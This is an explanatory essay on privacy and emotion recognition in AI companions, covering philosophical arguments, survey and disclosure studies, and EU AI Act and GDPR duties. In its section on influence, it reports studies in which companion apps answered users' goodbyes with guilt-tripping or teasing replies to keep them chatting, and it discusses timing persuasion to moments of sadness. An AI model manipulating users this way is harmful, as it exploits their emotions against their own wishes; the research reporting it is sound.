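Advertisers are also interested in people's emotions. *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* (Tech Policy Press) describes a trial at London Underground stations that was meant to prevent crime, measure passengers' satisfaction and raise revenue by attracting more advertisers. A single set of cameras can evidently serve all these purposes. Insurers would also gain from knowing which customers are often distressed, since distress may predict claims, but documented cases are harder to find, so for now this is only a plausible risk.

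A companion app's log of users' inferred emotions creates a privacy risk even though the provider is not an employer or insurer. The provider could sell the log, lose it to hackers, or pass it on when another company buys the business. An employer could also offer the app to staff as a benefit and ask for a summary of how they are doing. The provider can also use the inferences itself, by choosing the moment when a user is easiest to persuade.

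Banning only the harmful uses of emotion inferences, such as refusing someone a promotion because of a mood score, offers limited protection because the people affected usually can't tell when the ban has been violated. A worker who misses a promotion normally learns only that someone else got it, and a customer who sees an advertisement doesn't learn that the company chose the moment because she looked lonely.

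### A face managed for the camera

People who know that a camera is scoring their emotions may start to fake or hide them. In *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), written for the Institute for the Future of Work, Emine Akar expects employees to feign cheerfulness and students to hide confusion. Roemmich and colleagues connect this with emotional labour, sociologists' term for the work of displaying the feelings a job demands. They found in interviews that emotion AI could enforce those demands, but that workers could also display the required feelings to keep their real ones private.

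Managing one's face is a normal part of life, and often a kind one. A teacher hides her irritation from a struggling pupil, and a doctor sounds calmer than she feels. Prégent bases her defence of emotional privacy on the value of such control. The better objection to constant emotion recognition is therefore that it takes away the places where people can stop controlling their expressions, not that it makes them control them. A woman who has smiled at customers all day can let her face drop at home, and a companion app on the kitchen table may be the first thing there that records her expression.

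The evidence for this premise is limited. Much of it comes from small numbers of workers describing what they did or would do, and it concerns bosses, whom people have stronger reasons to please than an app. Users who don't know that the software reads their faces won't change their behavior, but they also can't choose what to hide.

### Doesn't everyone read faces?

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that friends, colleagues and shop assistants constantly read faces without permission, and nobody calls it a violation. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made this argument about security cameras, asking what distinguishes a camera from a neighbour watching the street from her window. In *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy*, he extends it to devices that read brains, saying that it is hard to define a violation of mental privacy without counting ordinary mind reading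 as one. Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, goes further and argues that strong protection for one person's mind restricts what others may do with their own.

Suppose a friend notices over coffee that a woman looks low, and asks about it. The woman says she slept badly, and the friend changes her mind. A month later the friend half remembers the conversation. If the friend had reported it to the woman's boss, both women would know that the friend had done something wrong.

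Suppose a companion app records "sad, 0.81" at 20:14, next to what the woman was saying. A year later, the entry is unchanged. Anyone with access can search for every evening with the same label, or for every user who looked sad while talking about money. They can also send the result to someone who has never met her, and she can't explain to that person that she had slept badly. Crutchfield's point about liberty doesn't fit this case well either, since stopping a company from keeping the file doesn't stop anyone from thinking.

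Other philosophers had already given Ryberg similar answers about cameras, pointing to the state's power over citizens and its ability to store footage. He replied that these may be real wrongs but have not been shown to be wrongs against privacy, because the philosophers had not identified a difference in the watching itself.

Prégent accepts his terms and tries to supply one. She argues that people read a face as part of an exchange in which the other person can correct them, while a machine produces a diagnosis. She adds that a series of small improvements can turn a practice into a different one, as happened when mobile phones became pocket computers on which calls hardly matter. But she assumes that a fully functional emotion reader has, by definition, crossed that threshold, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Her contrast also fits some systems badly, since a talking companion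 can say "you look sad", be told "no, just tired" and drop the subject.

It seems better to reject Ryberg's terms. Whether a confidence has been betrayed usually depends on what the listener does with it afterwards, and a doctor's gossip isn't harmless just because she heard the story legitimately. On this view, the objection holds for some systems, such as a robot that droops when its owner looks sad and stores nothing, which is more like a perceptive dog than a file. The case for special protection is strongest where a provider stores inferences, searches them or sends them elsewhere.

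### Following the information to its source

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has a theory that explains why passing things on matters so much. She calls it contextual integrity: information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. To describe a flow, one specifies

- the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about,
- the type of information, and
- the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent.

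A patient who tells her doctor about panic attacks expects the doctor to tell a specialist. If the doctor tells her employer, only the recipient has changed, but the flow of information now breaks the norms of medicine. In Nissenbaum's method, such a break counts as a violation at first sight, but the new flow can be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting as well as the old one or better.

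The setting of an empathic AI system is hard to define because a conversation with an AI companion resembles several older kinds of conversation, whose norms differ.

| If the conversation is like | Provider keeps a log of the user's moods | Provider passes the log to an advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a friend | Strange, since friends don't keep files | Betrayal |
| Seeing a therapist | Normal, if the notes stay confidential | Serious breach |
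| Writing a diary | Breach, since nobody else should read it | Breach |
| Calling customer service | Fairly ordinary | Unwelcome, though some customers would expect it |

The theory supports a fairly firm conclusion about advertisers but almost none about the log. Since companions are commonly marketed as friends, it seems reasonable to hold providers to the norms of friendship or therapy, but this is a moral judgement and doesn't follow from the theory.

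Prégent describes further problems with relying on established norms. In one of her scenarios, a man called Alfred wears glasses and a watch that monitor his stress. At dinner, his phone flashes "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is talking, and two guests see it. A reading meant for self-care has appeared among friends, who have no written norms about such readings. Established norms can also be bad, and once a hospital has written emotion monitoring into its protocols, an assessor who looks only at those norms may conclude that the monitoring is appropriate. Prégent proposes adding a fixed requirement to Nissenbaum's method, that people keep some ability to manage how easily others can read their feelings. Other interests could outweigh this right, but anyone who wanted to override it would have to justify doing so.

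### A wrong label and a right one

Inferences about emotion can harm a person's privacy whether or not they are accurate. If an app logs "angry" for a calm user with thick brows, anyone who reads the log gets a false picture of her. If she really is angry, they learn something she may have wanted to hide.

Better accuracy turns some of the first harm into the second. To see how much their relative weight matters, suppose that 100 of 2,000 users are distressed and compare two hypothetical systems.

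| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Finds distressed users | 30% | 90% |
| Flags other users by mistake | 5% | 1% |
| Users exposed | 30 | 90 |
| Users misrepresented | 95 | 19 |
| Total | 125 | 109 |

If exposure and misrepresentation are equally bad, the strong system does slightly less harm per user than the weak one. If exposure is more than about 1.3 times as bad, the strong system does more. The strong system would probably also attract more users, and even if the two harms are weighted equally, it would need only about 15% more users to do more total harm. The table leaves out benefits, such as a kind reply to someone who needed one, which also grow with accuracy.

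Julia Stoyanovich, who co-founded the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, doubts that emotion-reading tools can work, but says in NYU's *Why emotion-reading software could violate your privacy* that "we'd be in even more trouble if they worked well." One reason to agree is that when the software is unreliable, a user can deny what it infers about her by saying that the app is always wrong, and people will believe her.

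#### The surgeon

Prégent's thought experiment rules out error by stipulating that the system's inferences are flawless. Marie, a senior surgeon known for her composure, is in the middle of a bitter custody dispute. After a difficult morning, she arrives at the hospital, glad to have work to concentrate on. Monitors there check whether staff are fit to operate, and a screen displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed." The system locks Marie's authority to sign pre-operative orders, and the coordinator books her a compulsory debrief about her well-being. Nurses and doctors look up in surprise. In the shorter version in *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (Leiden University, 2026), the surgeon insists that she can do the operation and has to explain her divorce to argue the point.

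Marie has suffered a real loss, because she had kept the dispute out of the hospital and now her colleagues reinterpret her calm as a front. Better sensors wouldn't help, since the readings were accurate. So accuracy alone can't justify using a system like this.

Accuracy can matter, but a good part of the harm to Marie comes from the public alert and the automatic lock. If the screen showed the message only to her, she would lose much less, even though the reading would be just as accurate. Prégent recommends private or confidential checks for this case.

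Suppose surgeons with the same emotion reading as Marie made five times as many serious errors. Her patient would have a strong claim to another surgeon, and many people would accept some loss of her privacy. If the system guessed at random, the patient would have no such claim, and Marie would have lost a morning's work for nothing. To justify the intrusion, a system must therefore be accurate about what matters, in this case the risk of serious errors, though accuracy alone isn't sufficient.

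The story also doesn't make clear whether the system is flawless only at detecting distress or also at judging whether a distressed surgeon is unfit to operate. If it is flawless at both, Marie isn't ready and her protest is mistaken. If it is flawless only at detecting distress, the hospital has made an ordinary error by treating distress as incapacity. Many readers' sympathy for Marie probably depends on the second version, in which an inference is inaccurate.

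Prégent concludes that the accuracy of emotion recognition doesn't straightforwardly justify its use and may sometimes be a reason for restraint. But she accepts some uses, such as detecting pain or fear in people with dementia who can no longer describe what they feel.

#### When the face overrules the words

Prégent's deeper worry is that accurate readings would change what expressions are for. She imagines a minister who apologises on television after a fatal stabbing while viewers' phones display "remorse (10%)". Commentators discuss the score and ignore the minister's reasons. But Prégent argues that an apology is also a commitment, which people can make sincerely before their feelings match it.

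She argues that some goods would be lost even if manners adapted, as they have to other technologies, and people learned to ignore the score. If others check every apology against a reading of the speaker's emotions, nobody can take responsibility for a position they are still growing into. This prediction assumes a society in which everyone has perfect emotion readers, and no present evidence tests it. A smaller version is easier to imagine now, in which a user tells her AI companion that she has forgiven her brother and it responds to the anger on her face. Some users would find that perceptive, while others would feel that it had refused to take their word.

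### What people say when asked

Contextual integrity depends on norms, and one way to discover them is to ask people. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew they had been subject to emotion AI at work. The researchers asked the other nine to imagine that monitoring they already experienced, such as video cameras, could also detect their emotions. To avoid steering the answers, the interviewers didn't use words such as "AI" or "surveillance" unless the participant used them first.

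In 15 interviews, workers saw emotion AI as a deep violation of their privacy. They described or expected harm to their mental health, reputation, relationships and freedom to act. This is enough interviews to identify kinds of objection, but not to measure how common they are. The workers were also talking about employers who could dismiss them.

Roemmich and Andalibi's survey provides quantitative evidence that the interviews lack. They questioned 300 people who represented the American population by sex, age and race, and another 385 from minority groups (people of colour, gender minorities and people with mental illness). Each participant judged 56 scenarios, which combined two settings (work and health care), two kinds of input (images or video, and speech or text) and 14 purposes. Judgements were generally unfavourable even though every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality,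 the usual remedies for privacy concerns.

Participants' judgments depended a good deal on a system's purpose. At work, they judged systems that supported mental health at group level or improved safety more favorably than those that diagnosed medical conditions. In health care, they judged all but one of the purposes negatively. Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that Nissenbaum's list should include purpose. The minority sample was more worried about privacy overall but more positive about purposes that could improve support or access to care, so a single average would misrepresent both groups.

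Participants disliked readings of the face more than readings of speech or text, although they rated both low. (One sentence in the manuscript has this reversed, but the discussion around it and a heading in Roemmich's 2025 dissertation, *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, support this version.) A provider that adds a camera to a voice assistant therefore adds the input people like least.

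*Feeling unheard* (UMSI, 2025) reports a broader survey that asked nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion recognition in 11 settings, including cars, children's toys, social media and personal pursuits. Comfort was low in all of them, though highest in health care. People minded the detection of happiness and surprise somewhat less than that of other emotions. The article describes marginalised groups as less comfortable, but also reports that people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings, except for public spaces and job interviews.

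All three studies were done in the United States by overlapping groups of researchers at Michigan, some of whom campaign for regulation. The results may still be right, but a replication by researchers elsewhere would be welcome. None of the studies focused on people who use AI companions, who may be more comfortable with emotion recognition than average because they chose the product. Many participants may also have been reacting to a technology they had only just heard of. Most people don't know emotion AI exists, according to Georgia Tech (2025), which reports on workshops in Atlanta where people could try it.

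## Do people reveal more to a system that seems to care?

People who say in a survey that they dislike emotion recognition can still confide in a system that answers them kindly. Suppose a user frowns as she tells her companion app that her weekend was fine. The app estimates that she is sad and replies that it sounds like a hard couple of days. She then mentions a quarrel with her brother, and her face becomes livelier as she describes it. The app now has more of her speech and facial expressions to analyze, and the topic of the quarrel helps it interpret both.

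This is a loop with three links:

1. The system's estimate of the user's emotion changes its reply.
2. The reply encourages her to disclose more.
3. What she discloses makes the next estimate more informative.

A security camera doesn't create this loop because it doesn't respond. Researchers have tested the links in the loop separately, mostly without a camera, but none of the experiments below tested the whole loop with the same people.

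### Does the reading change the reply?

There is direct evidence for the first link. In the robot interviews about pain described in *Empathic Grounding* (Arjmand, Nouraei and colleagues, 2024), software labelled each participant's expression 15 times a second. A language model then received the words of each answer, along with the two most common labels for that answer other than "neutral". Afterwards, the researchers worked out what the model would have replied without the labels.

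One participant smiled while describing the weather as "cloudy", and the robot said it was glad that they found joy in it. Without the emotion label from the camera, it would have remarked that it looked like a cloudy day. Another participant smiled while confirming a recent painful experience, and the robot praised their honesty and strength. Without the label, it would have expressed sympathy with a concerned face. The model's explanation was that happiness indicated a resilient attitude. If the smile was only polite, the participant received less sympathy because of the camera.

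*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) reports that human and AI judges found a tutor's replies more empathetic when the language model received information about facial movements. This held for every model tested.

### Does a caring reply draw out more?

Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) measured disclosure directly in *A Robot That Listens*. Their robot asked participants nine increasingly personal questions, ending with whose death in their family would disturb them most. One version only asked the questions. A second also reacted during the answers with sounds such as "oh no...", chosen based on the sentiment of the participant's words. The third reacted in the same way and also followed each answer with a sympathetic paraphrase. The final analysis included 20 participants for each version.

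The median number of utterances was 249 with the first robot, 499.5 with the second and 625.5 with the third, but only the difference between the first and the third was statistically significant. The evidence that people also said more intimate things is weaker. A language model rated how much information, thought and feeling each answer contained, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. A test for a steady rise from the first robot to the third barely reached significance for information (p = .049) and feeling (p = .046), and did not reach it for thought.

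The experiment also lacked a robot that responded attentively but ignored sentiment. It therefore shows that people talk more to a listener that responds, but not that they do so because it responds to their emotions. Participants did not rate the more talkative robots as significantly more empathic or feel closer to them, so people may open up without feeling especially cared for. TANDE can't settle the question either, because Gedeus and colleagues recorded no audio, partly to encourage openness, and so could not measure how much people disclosed.

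Believing that nobody is watching may affect disclosure more than the wording of a reply does. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had people talk to a virtual interviewer with audio and video running. They told some participants that a computer controlled it and others that a person in another room did. Among the 154 people in the analysis, those who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of self-disclosure and less effort to make a good impression. Whether a person was really operating the interviewer affected only ratings of its usability. The researchers excluded participants who didn't believe what they had been told, which may have made the two groups less comparable. With a companion app, the worry is that users may relax because "it's only a computer" even though the service provider's staff can read the conversation later.

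Other evidence suggests that a more human-like system can make people more guarded:

- *From robots to chatbots* (2025), a review, describes a counselling chatbot to which users disclosed less when it had a visual interface cue.
- In the randomised trial *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who typed to a chatbot disclosed more than those who spoke to one.
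- *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) found that people whose first session asked for emotional disclosure were more comfortable with a chatbot that said it would not remember them.

A camera alone may have little effect on how much people disclose. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, a comparison of online interviews by human interviewers, found no systematic difference in disclosure between these formats. But most of these experiments were short, and *Talking surveys* (2026) cites research in which people disclosed more as their bond with an agent grew over time.

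### What chatbot users say about empathy and privacy

In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (October 2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 adults in the United States over Zoom about how a chatbot's apparent empathy affects their privacy. They recruited participants through the research platform Prolific between June and August 2025, and left privacy out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people already worried about it. Participants were between 18 and 64, and 13 were men. All had used ChatGPT, had turned to chatbots for therapy or companionship, and had perceived empathy from one at least once. Three researchers coded the transcripts for themes.

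Participants described five components of empathy, which affected their privacy in different ways.

| Component | Did participants find it in chatbots? | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a person's thoughts, situation or feelings | Yes | They felt seen, and some shared more context |
| Resonating (feeling the same emotion) and caring | Mostly no | Some felt less embarrassed to confide, others were less willing |
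| Expressing support without judgement | Yes | It built trust and lowered their guard |
| Helping, with advice or an honest challenge | Yes | Kind words that replaced help after an error felt manipulative to a few |

Almost all participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed simulation, and almost all also said they shared more when they perceived it. Some had discussed grief or trauma. Knowing the empathy was artificial evidently did not stop them from sharing, so a notice reminding users that they are talking to software may not make them much more careful.

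Empathy may also create a false sense of protection. A few participants (one to five, by the paper's definitions) assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would guard their information better. Cao and colleagues report in their results that "most" participants (12 to 15) took no protective measures, but in their discussion they write "almost all" (16 to 20). They suggest that perceived empathy may make people feel less need for protection, but participants didn't explain their inaction, and some may have known of no useful measure. A few typed instead of speaking because they feared getting carried away in a voice conversation. The randomised trial above gives little support to that strategy, since typing was associated with more disclosure.

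Participants wanted to choose how much empathy a chatbot showed, and to stop it from bringing up in one context what they had confided in another. They also asked for clearer information about who could see their conversations, proof of deletion, automatic deletion and password protection.

Interviews can show how people understand their own behaviour, but not that empathy caused the disclosure. Someone who has just lost a parent may both look for a sympathetic chatbot and have more to confide. The sample also left out people who find chatbots cold.

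The study covered chatbots that people type or speak to, not systems that read faces. It makes the second link more plausible for video, because the participants didn't need a humanlike listener to open up. It can't show whether people reveal more when replies are based on their faces rather than their words, or how they behave when they know a camera is on. One participant valued a chatbot for recognising reasons for their feelings that they hadn't mentioned. A camera might make such replies more common, but it might also lead to more replies that feel misplaced, and participants who felt manipulated became less open.

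### Does disclosure improve the next reading?

The third link has some support when emotion is estimated from words. El-Tawil and colleagues found that a language model judged speakers' feelings far better when the subject mattered to the speakers. But they compared different passages and did not check whether estimates improved after a particular person opened up.

There is evidence that people's faces are more expressive with a system that reacts to them. Tran and colleagues used emotion software to score facial expressiveness from 0 to 100. The median was 17 for people whose robot only asked questions, and about 43 for both groups whose robot reacted. The score includes mouth opening, so some of the difference may come from people talking more. People may also have been mirroring the robot's expressions. The Daily Dot also quotes the abstract of a paper on virtual interviewing, which reports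 that people displayed sadness more intensely when they believed they were facing a computer.

A more expressive face gives software more to analyze, but none of these experiments tested whether the software then identified people's feelings more accurately. Even if accuracy stays the same, the provider's record becomes more revealing because it holds what the user confided alongside each emotion label.

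### Can a company use emotion readings to influence people?

The fear is that a company will detect when a user is lonely or wavering and use that moment to keep her talking or sell her something. Researchers have observed parts of this, but in systems that did not use emotion recognition.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user in 200 conversations with each of six apps, sending a farewell after four exchanges. Two researchers judged whether the replies were manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something by leaving.

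| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish, a wellness app | 0% |

The widely quotable average of 37% leaves out Flourish. Including it gives 31%.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which it gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, people on average stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. All five manipulative replies prolonged the conversation. Curiosity and anger explained much of the effect, but enjoyment did not. The researchers coded 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave.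 A further experiment found that the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose users in the long run.

These apps reacted to a typed goodbye, and the experiment used fixed replies, so neither required information about the user's feelings. A camera could extend the tactic to people who leave without saying goodbye. In three collections of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12 to 23% contained a farewell. Software might detect boredom or wandering eyes in some of the others. This is an inference; the researchers did not observe any app doing it.

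In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people shopped for an e-book. Persuasion by a chat assistant changed which book they chose without reducing how much they valued it, but the assistant did not read their emotions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) is more relevant because it examines hidden adaptation to physiological signals, and it reports that this adaptation shapes how a language model persuades. A camera can estimate one such signal, the pulse, though less reliably during conversation.

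Poor accuracy protects users less than it may seem to, because a company that sells to a million people doesn't need to read any particular person correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of users buy when an offer arrives at a random moment, and 2.2% buy when it arrives while the software labels them "sad". One million offers timed this way would bring 22,000 sales instead of 20,000, even if most of the labels were wrong.

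### Do the benefits need a camera?

People can benefit from disclosing personal information. *A Mobile Application-Based Relational Agent as a Health Professional for COVID-19 Patients* summarises research in which military personnel were more willing to report symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on paper forms, including anonymous ones. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. The privacy risk therefore comes partly from something that users want and sometimes need.

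*The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (Park, Yoon and Lee, 2025) describes the experiment that best isolates the camera's contribution. Seventy people talked with an avatar about romantic problems for 15 minutes. In three conditions, the avatar's face stayed neutral, matched the sentiment of its own words, or also responded to the participant's expression through a camera. The researchers kept the style and content of the dialogue constant, so the camera changed only the avatar's face.

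People felt emotionally closer to the camera-guided avatar than to the neutral one. They also felt closer to it than to the expressive avatar without a camera, but that difference was only marginally significant (p < .10). The three groups didn't differ significantly in how well they felt understood. Park and colleagues call the evidence strong, but with 23 or 24 people per group, it remains unclear whether the camera added anything beyond a suitably expressive face. The study did not measure disclosure.

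A text-only system can also gain trust by adapting to emotion. In a pilot by Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, 30 friends and relatives of the researchers discussed invented computer problems with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot adapted to the sentiment of their messages rated their trust in it at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for an unemotional version. Both versions solved the problem about equally often, and negative feelings fell by a similar amount with each. If users who trust a chatbot more also reveal more to it, adapting to emotion could increase privacy risks without making the chatbot more helpful.

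Cameras can still improve replies when people say little. Most participants in Hong and colleagues' robot experiment preferred the apology adapted to their reactions on video. During a conversation, the user's words provide much of the information needed for a sympathetic reply, and some people find a reactive avatar distracting. Twelve of TANDE's 36 participants preferred the version that neither nodded nor murmured, and one said it let them focus on their own feelings. The camera is harder to replace for people who cannot put their feelings into words, such as those with advanced dementia, but they are also among the least able to judge what a system is learning about them.

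## What does the law require of service providers?

The European Union (EU) has the most specific rules for companies that run emotion recognition systems. Its AI Act explicitly regulates emotion recognition, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the personal data that these systems use. The United States has no comparable federal law, so companies there face different rules in each state, most of them written with fingerprints and face recognition in mind.

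### Who is responsible for a companion app?

The AI Act divides its duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and brings it to market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this means the deployer decides what the system is for and how to use it, even if it has no technical control over the system. One company can be both. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers.

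A company that runs a companion app on its own servers therefore appears to hold both roles, since it brought the product to market and decides what happens to the camera's readings. A developer that builds Hume AI's scores into an app and sells the app under its own name becomes the app's provider.

The law is harder to apply to a robot like the familiar, which analyses its owner's face on board. After the sale, the owner decides when and where it runs, but as a private person she is outside the definition of a deployer. If the maker no longer has any control over its use, the robot has a provider but perhaps no deployer. Only deployers must tell people that a system is reading their emotions, so the owner's dinner guests might have no right to be told. The Commission doesn't discuss this case.

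### What counts as an emotion recognition system?

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.

The Act's *Recital 18*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, gives examples of emotions, including happiness, sadness, anger, shame and amusement. (Recitals are numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble that explain its aims without creating duties themselves.) The recital leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also leaves out the mere detection of obvious expressions, such as a smile or a frown, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion.

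Software that records a raised lip corner therefore falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, but it falls within the definition once it labels that movement "happy". The Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans give the example of a broadcaster counting how often its presenters smile, which is not emotion recognition. This distinction fits the psychology well, because the doubtful step is inferring a feeling from a movement. But a company can store a log of action units for a year without triggering these rules, then quickly compute emotions from it.

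Because the definition refers to a system's purpose, a vision-language model isn't obviously an emotion recognition system just because it could describe a sad face if asked. A service provider gives it that purpose by instructing it to adapt to the user's expression. The definition doesn't mention written labels, so a system that only makes its replies gentler arguably counts too.

Typed words aren't biometric data, so a chatbot that infers sadness only from messages falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The Act is therefore stricter about inferring emotions from video than from text, which is a little odd, since people's words can reveal more about their feelings than their faces do.

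### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 (reprinted by the German consultancy DATUREX) cites the imbalance of power in those settings and the intrusiveness of the technology as reasons. It also lists the technology's main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues used the same three criteria to grade the evidence.

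The Commission published its guidelines on the bans two days after the bans took effect, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Under the guidelines, the ban covers job applicants as well as staff, and the exceptions are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use it to justify looking for thieves. General monitoring of stress at work doesn't fall under the medical exception.

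A call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. One camera or microphone often picks up both groups, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* concludes that deployers then need safeguards to keep the system from detecting workers' emotions. It also finds that neither the definition of emotion recognition nor the two exceptions to the prohibition are entirely straightforward.

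Attention is one area where the law is hard to apply. The Commission treats it as banned for a school to use emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest, but allows exam software that only tracks where students are looking. A supplier could describe much the same product as either one.

The Dutch data protection authority had asked for views on the ban before the Commission published. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, replied in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) that the ban should cover every setting. It argued mainly that the systems don't work and that they harm privacy whether or not they work.

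The first argument overstates the evidence, since a visible expression does change how likely an emotion is, and it weakens as systems improve. The second could apply to a companion app. But the legislators' own reason, that workers and pupils can't easily refuse, is weaker for a product adults choose to install.

EPIC's more lasting point is that when a system violates someone's rights, it may be unclear whether the maker or the user of the system is at fault. Deployers may not know a product's limits because its maker advertised it deceptively, and the people it analysed often don't know it exists. The Commission's guidelines answered many questions about the scope of the ban, but they don't specify who must compensate whom.

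### Which duties apply today?

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus". It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, the Act's strictest class short of a ban, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready. It did not postpone the notice requirement for emotion recognition.

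| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Don't infer emotions at work or in education | Provider and deployer | 2 February 2025 |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated speech, images, video and text in machine-readable form | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
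| Meet the requirements for high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the marking duty is the only transparency rule that received extra time. Companies that breach a transparency duty risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million or 7%.

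#### The notice

The Commission gives an example close to a companion app, in which a pop-up tells players before a computer game starts that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The deployer must give this kind of notice to everyone the system analyses, including children, no later than their first exposure and in a form that people with disabilities can use.

The notice required by the AI Act doesn't have to explain why the company reads emotions or what else it does with the video, although the GDPR requires the company to explain both. Giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

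The duty covers later analysis of recordings as well as live analysis. If a company stored video of its users and ran an emotion model over it a year later, it would have to tell those users about the analysis. A system built only for scientific research falls outside the Act.

#### The high-risk class

The European Commission states that every emotion recognition system is high-risk unless the Act bans it. Its May 2026 draft guidance, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, has a separate section on these systems. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the draft covers even smartwatches that infer feelings from heart rate. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that estimating a customer's age or sex for personalised advertising is not high-risk, though people still have a right to be told about such a system.

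From December 2027, a provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document its design, log its operation, allow for human oversight and have the system assessed before sale. The provider must also write instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. Few published tests report results by age or disability, so many providers would have to produce these figures for the first time.

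However, the instructions are for deployers. When one company is both provider and deployer, it is the intended reader of its own instructions, and the Act gives users of a companion app no clear right to see the accuracy figures.

The amended Act also contains an exception for older products. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is easy to tell whether a companion robot is still the same model, but an app may get a new language model every few months. Whether the app keeps the exception will depend largely on which of those updates regulators consider significant.

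### When does the GDPR treat a face or a feeling as sensitive?

The GDPR, which the omnibus did not affect, covers any information about an identifiable person. In a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. An emotion label attached to a user's account is therefore personal data even if it is wrong. The company must have a legal ground for creating the label, tell the user the purpose, and give her a copy if she asks.

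For "special categories" of data, the company also needs explicit consent or one of a few other grounds, such as medical care. These categories include health, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. As Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga pointed out, emotion isn't on the list, so an emotion inference is covered only if it also falls into one of the listed categories.

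Health is the sensitive information that emotion recognition is most likely to reveal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, described how software may infer health or political opinions from faces in a 2021 paper reproduced by the Slovenian law firm Pirc Musar. A camera at a political event could reveal attitudes through the audience's reactions, and a record of someone's emotions over time could point to depression. The EDPS also warned that people tend to treat the software's results as facts regardless of its accuracy. It said people should control how long their results are treated as valid, since old ones may no longer be true of them.

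The Court of Justice has read the special categories broadly. In 2022 it held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case against Meta it added that neither the accuracy of the information nor the company's intention matters. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even when the buyer might be shopping for someone else. These rulings make it hard for a provider to argue that, because its software is often wrong, a log suggesting depression isn't health data.

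The rulings must have some limit, or almost any video would be special-category data because it shows skin colour and glasses. Under the GDPR's preamble, photographs aren't automatically biometric data. The classification below is an interpretation of the law and the cases, and a court might disagree with parts of it.

| What the company holds | Special-category data? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary video of a user's face | Not automatically |
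| A face template used to recognise her at login | Yes, as biometric data |
| One entry reading "sad, 0.81" | Probably not |
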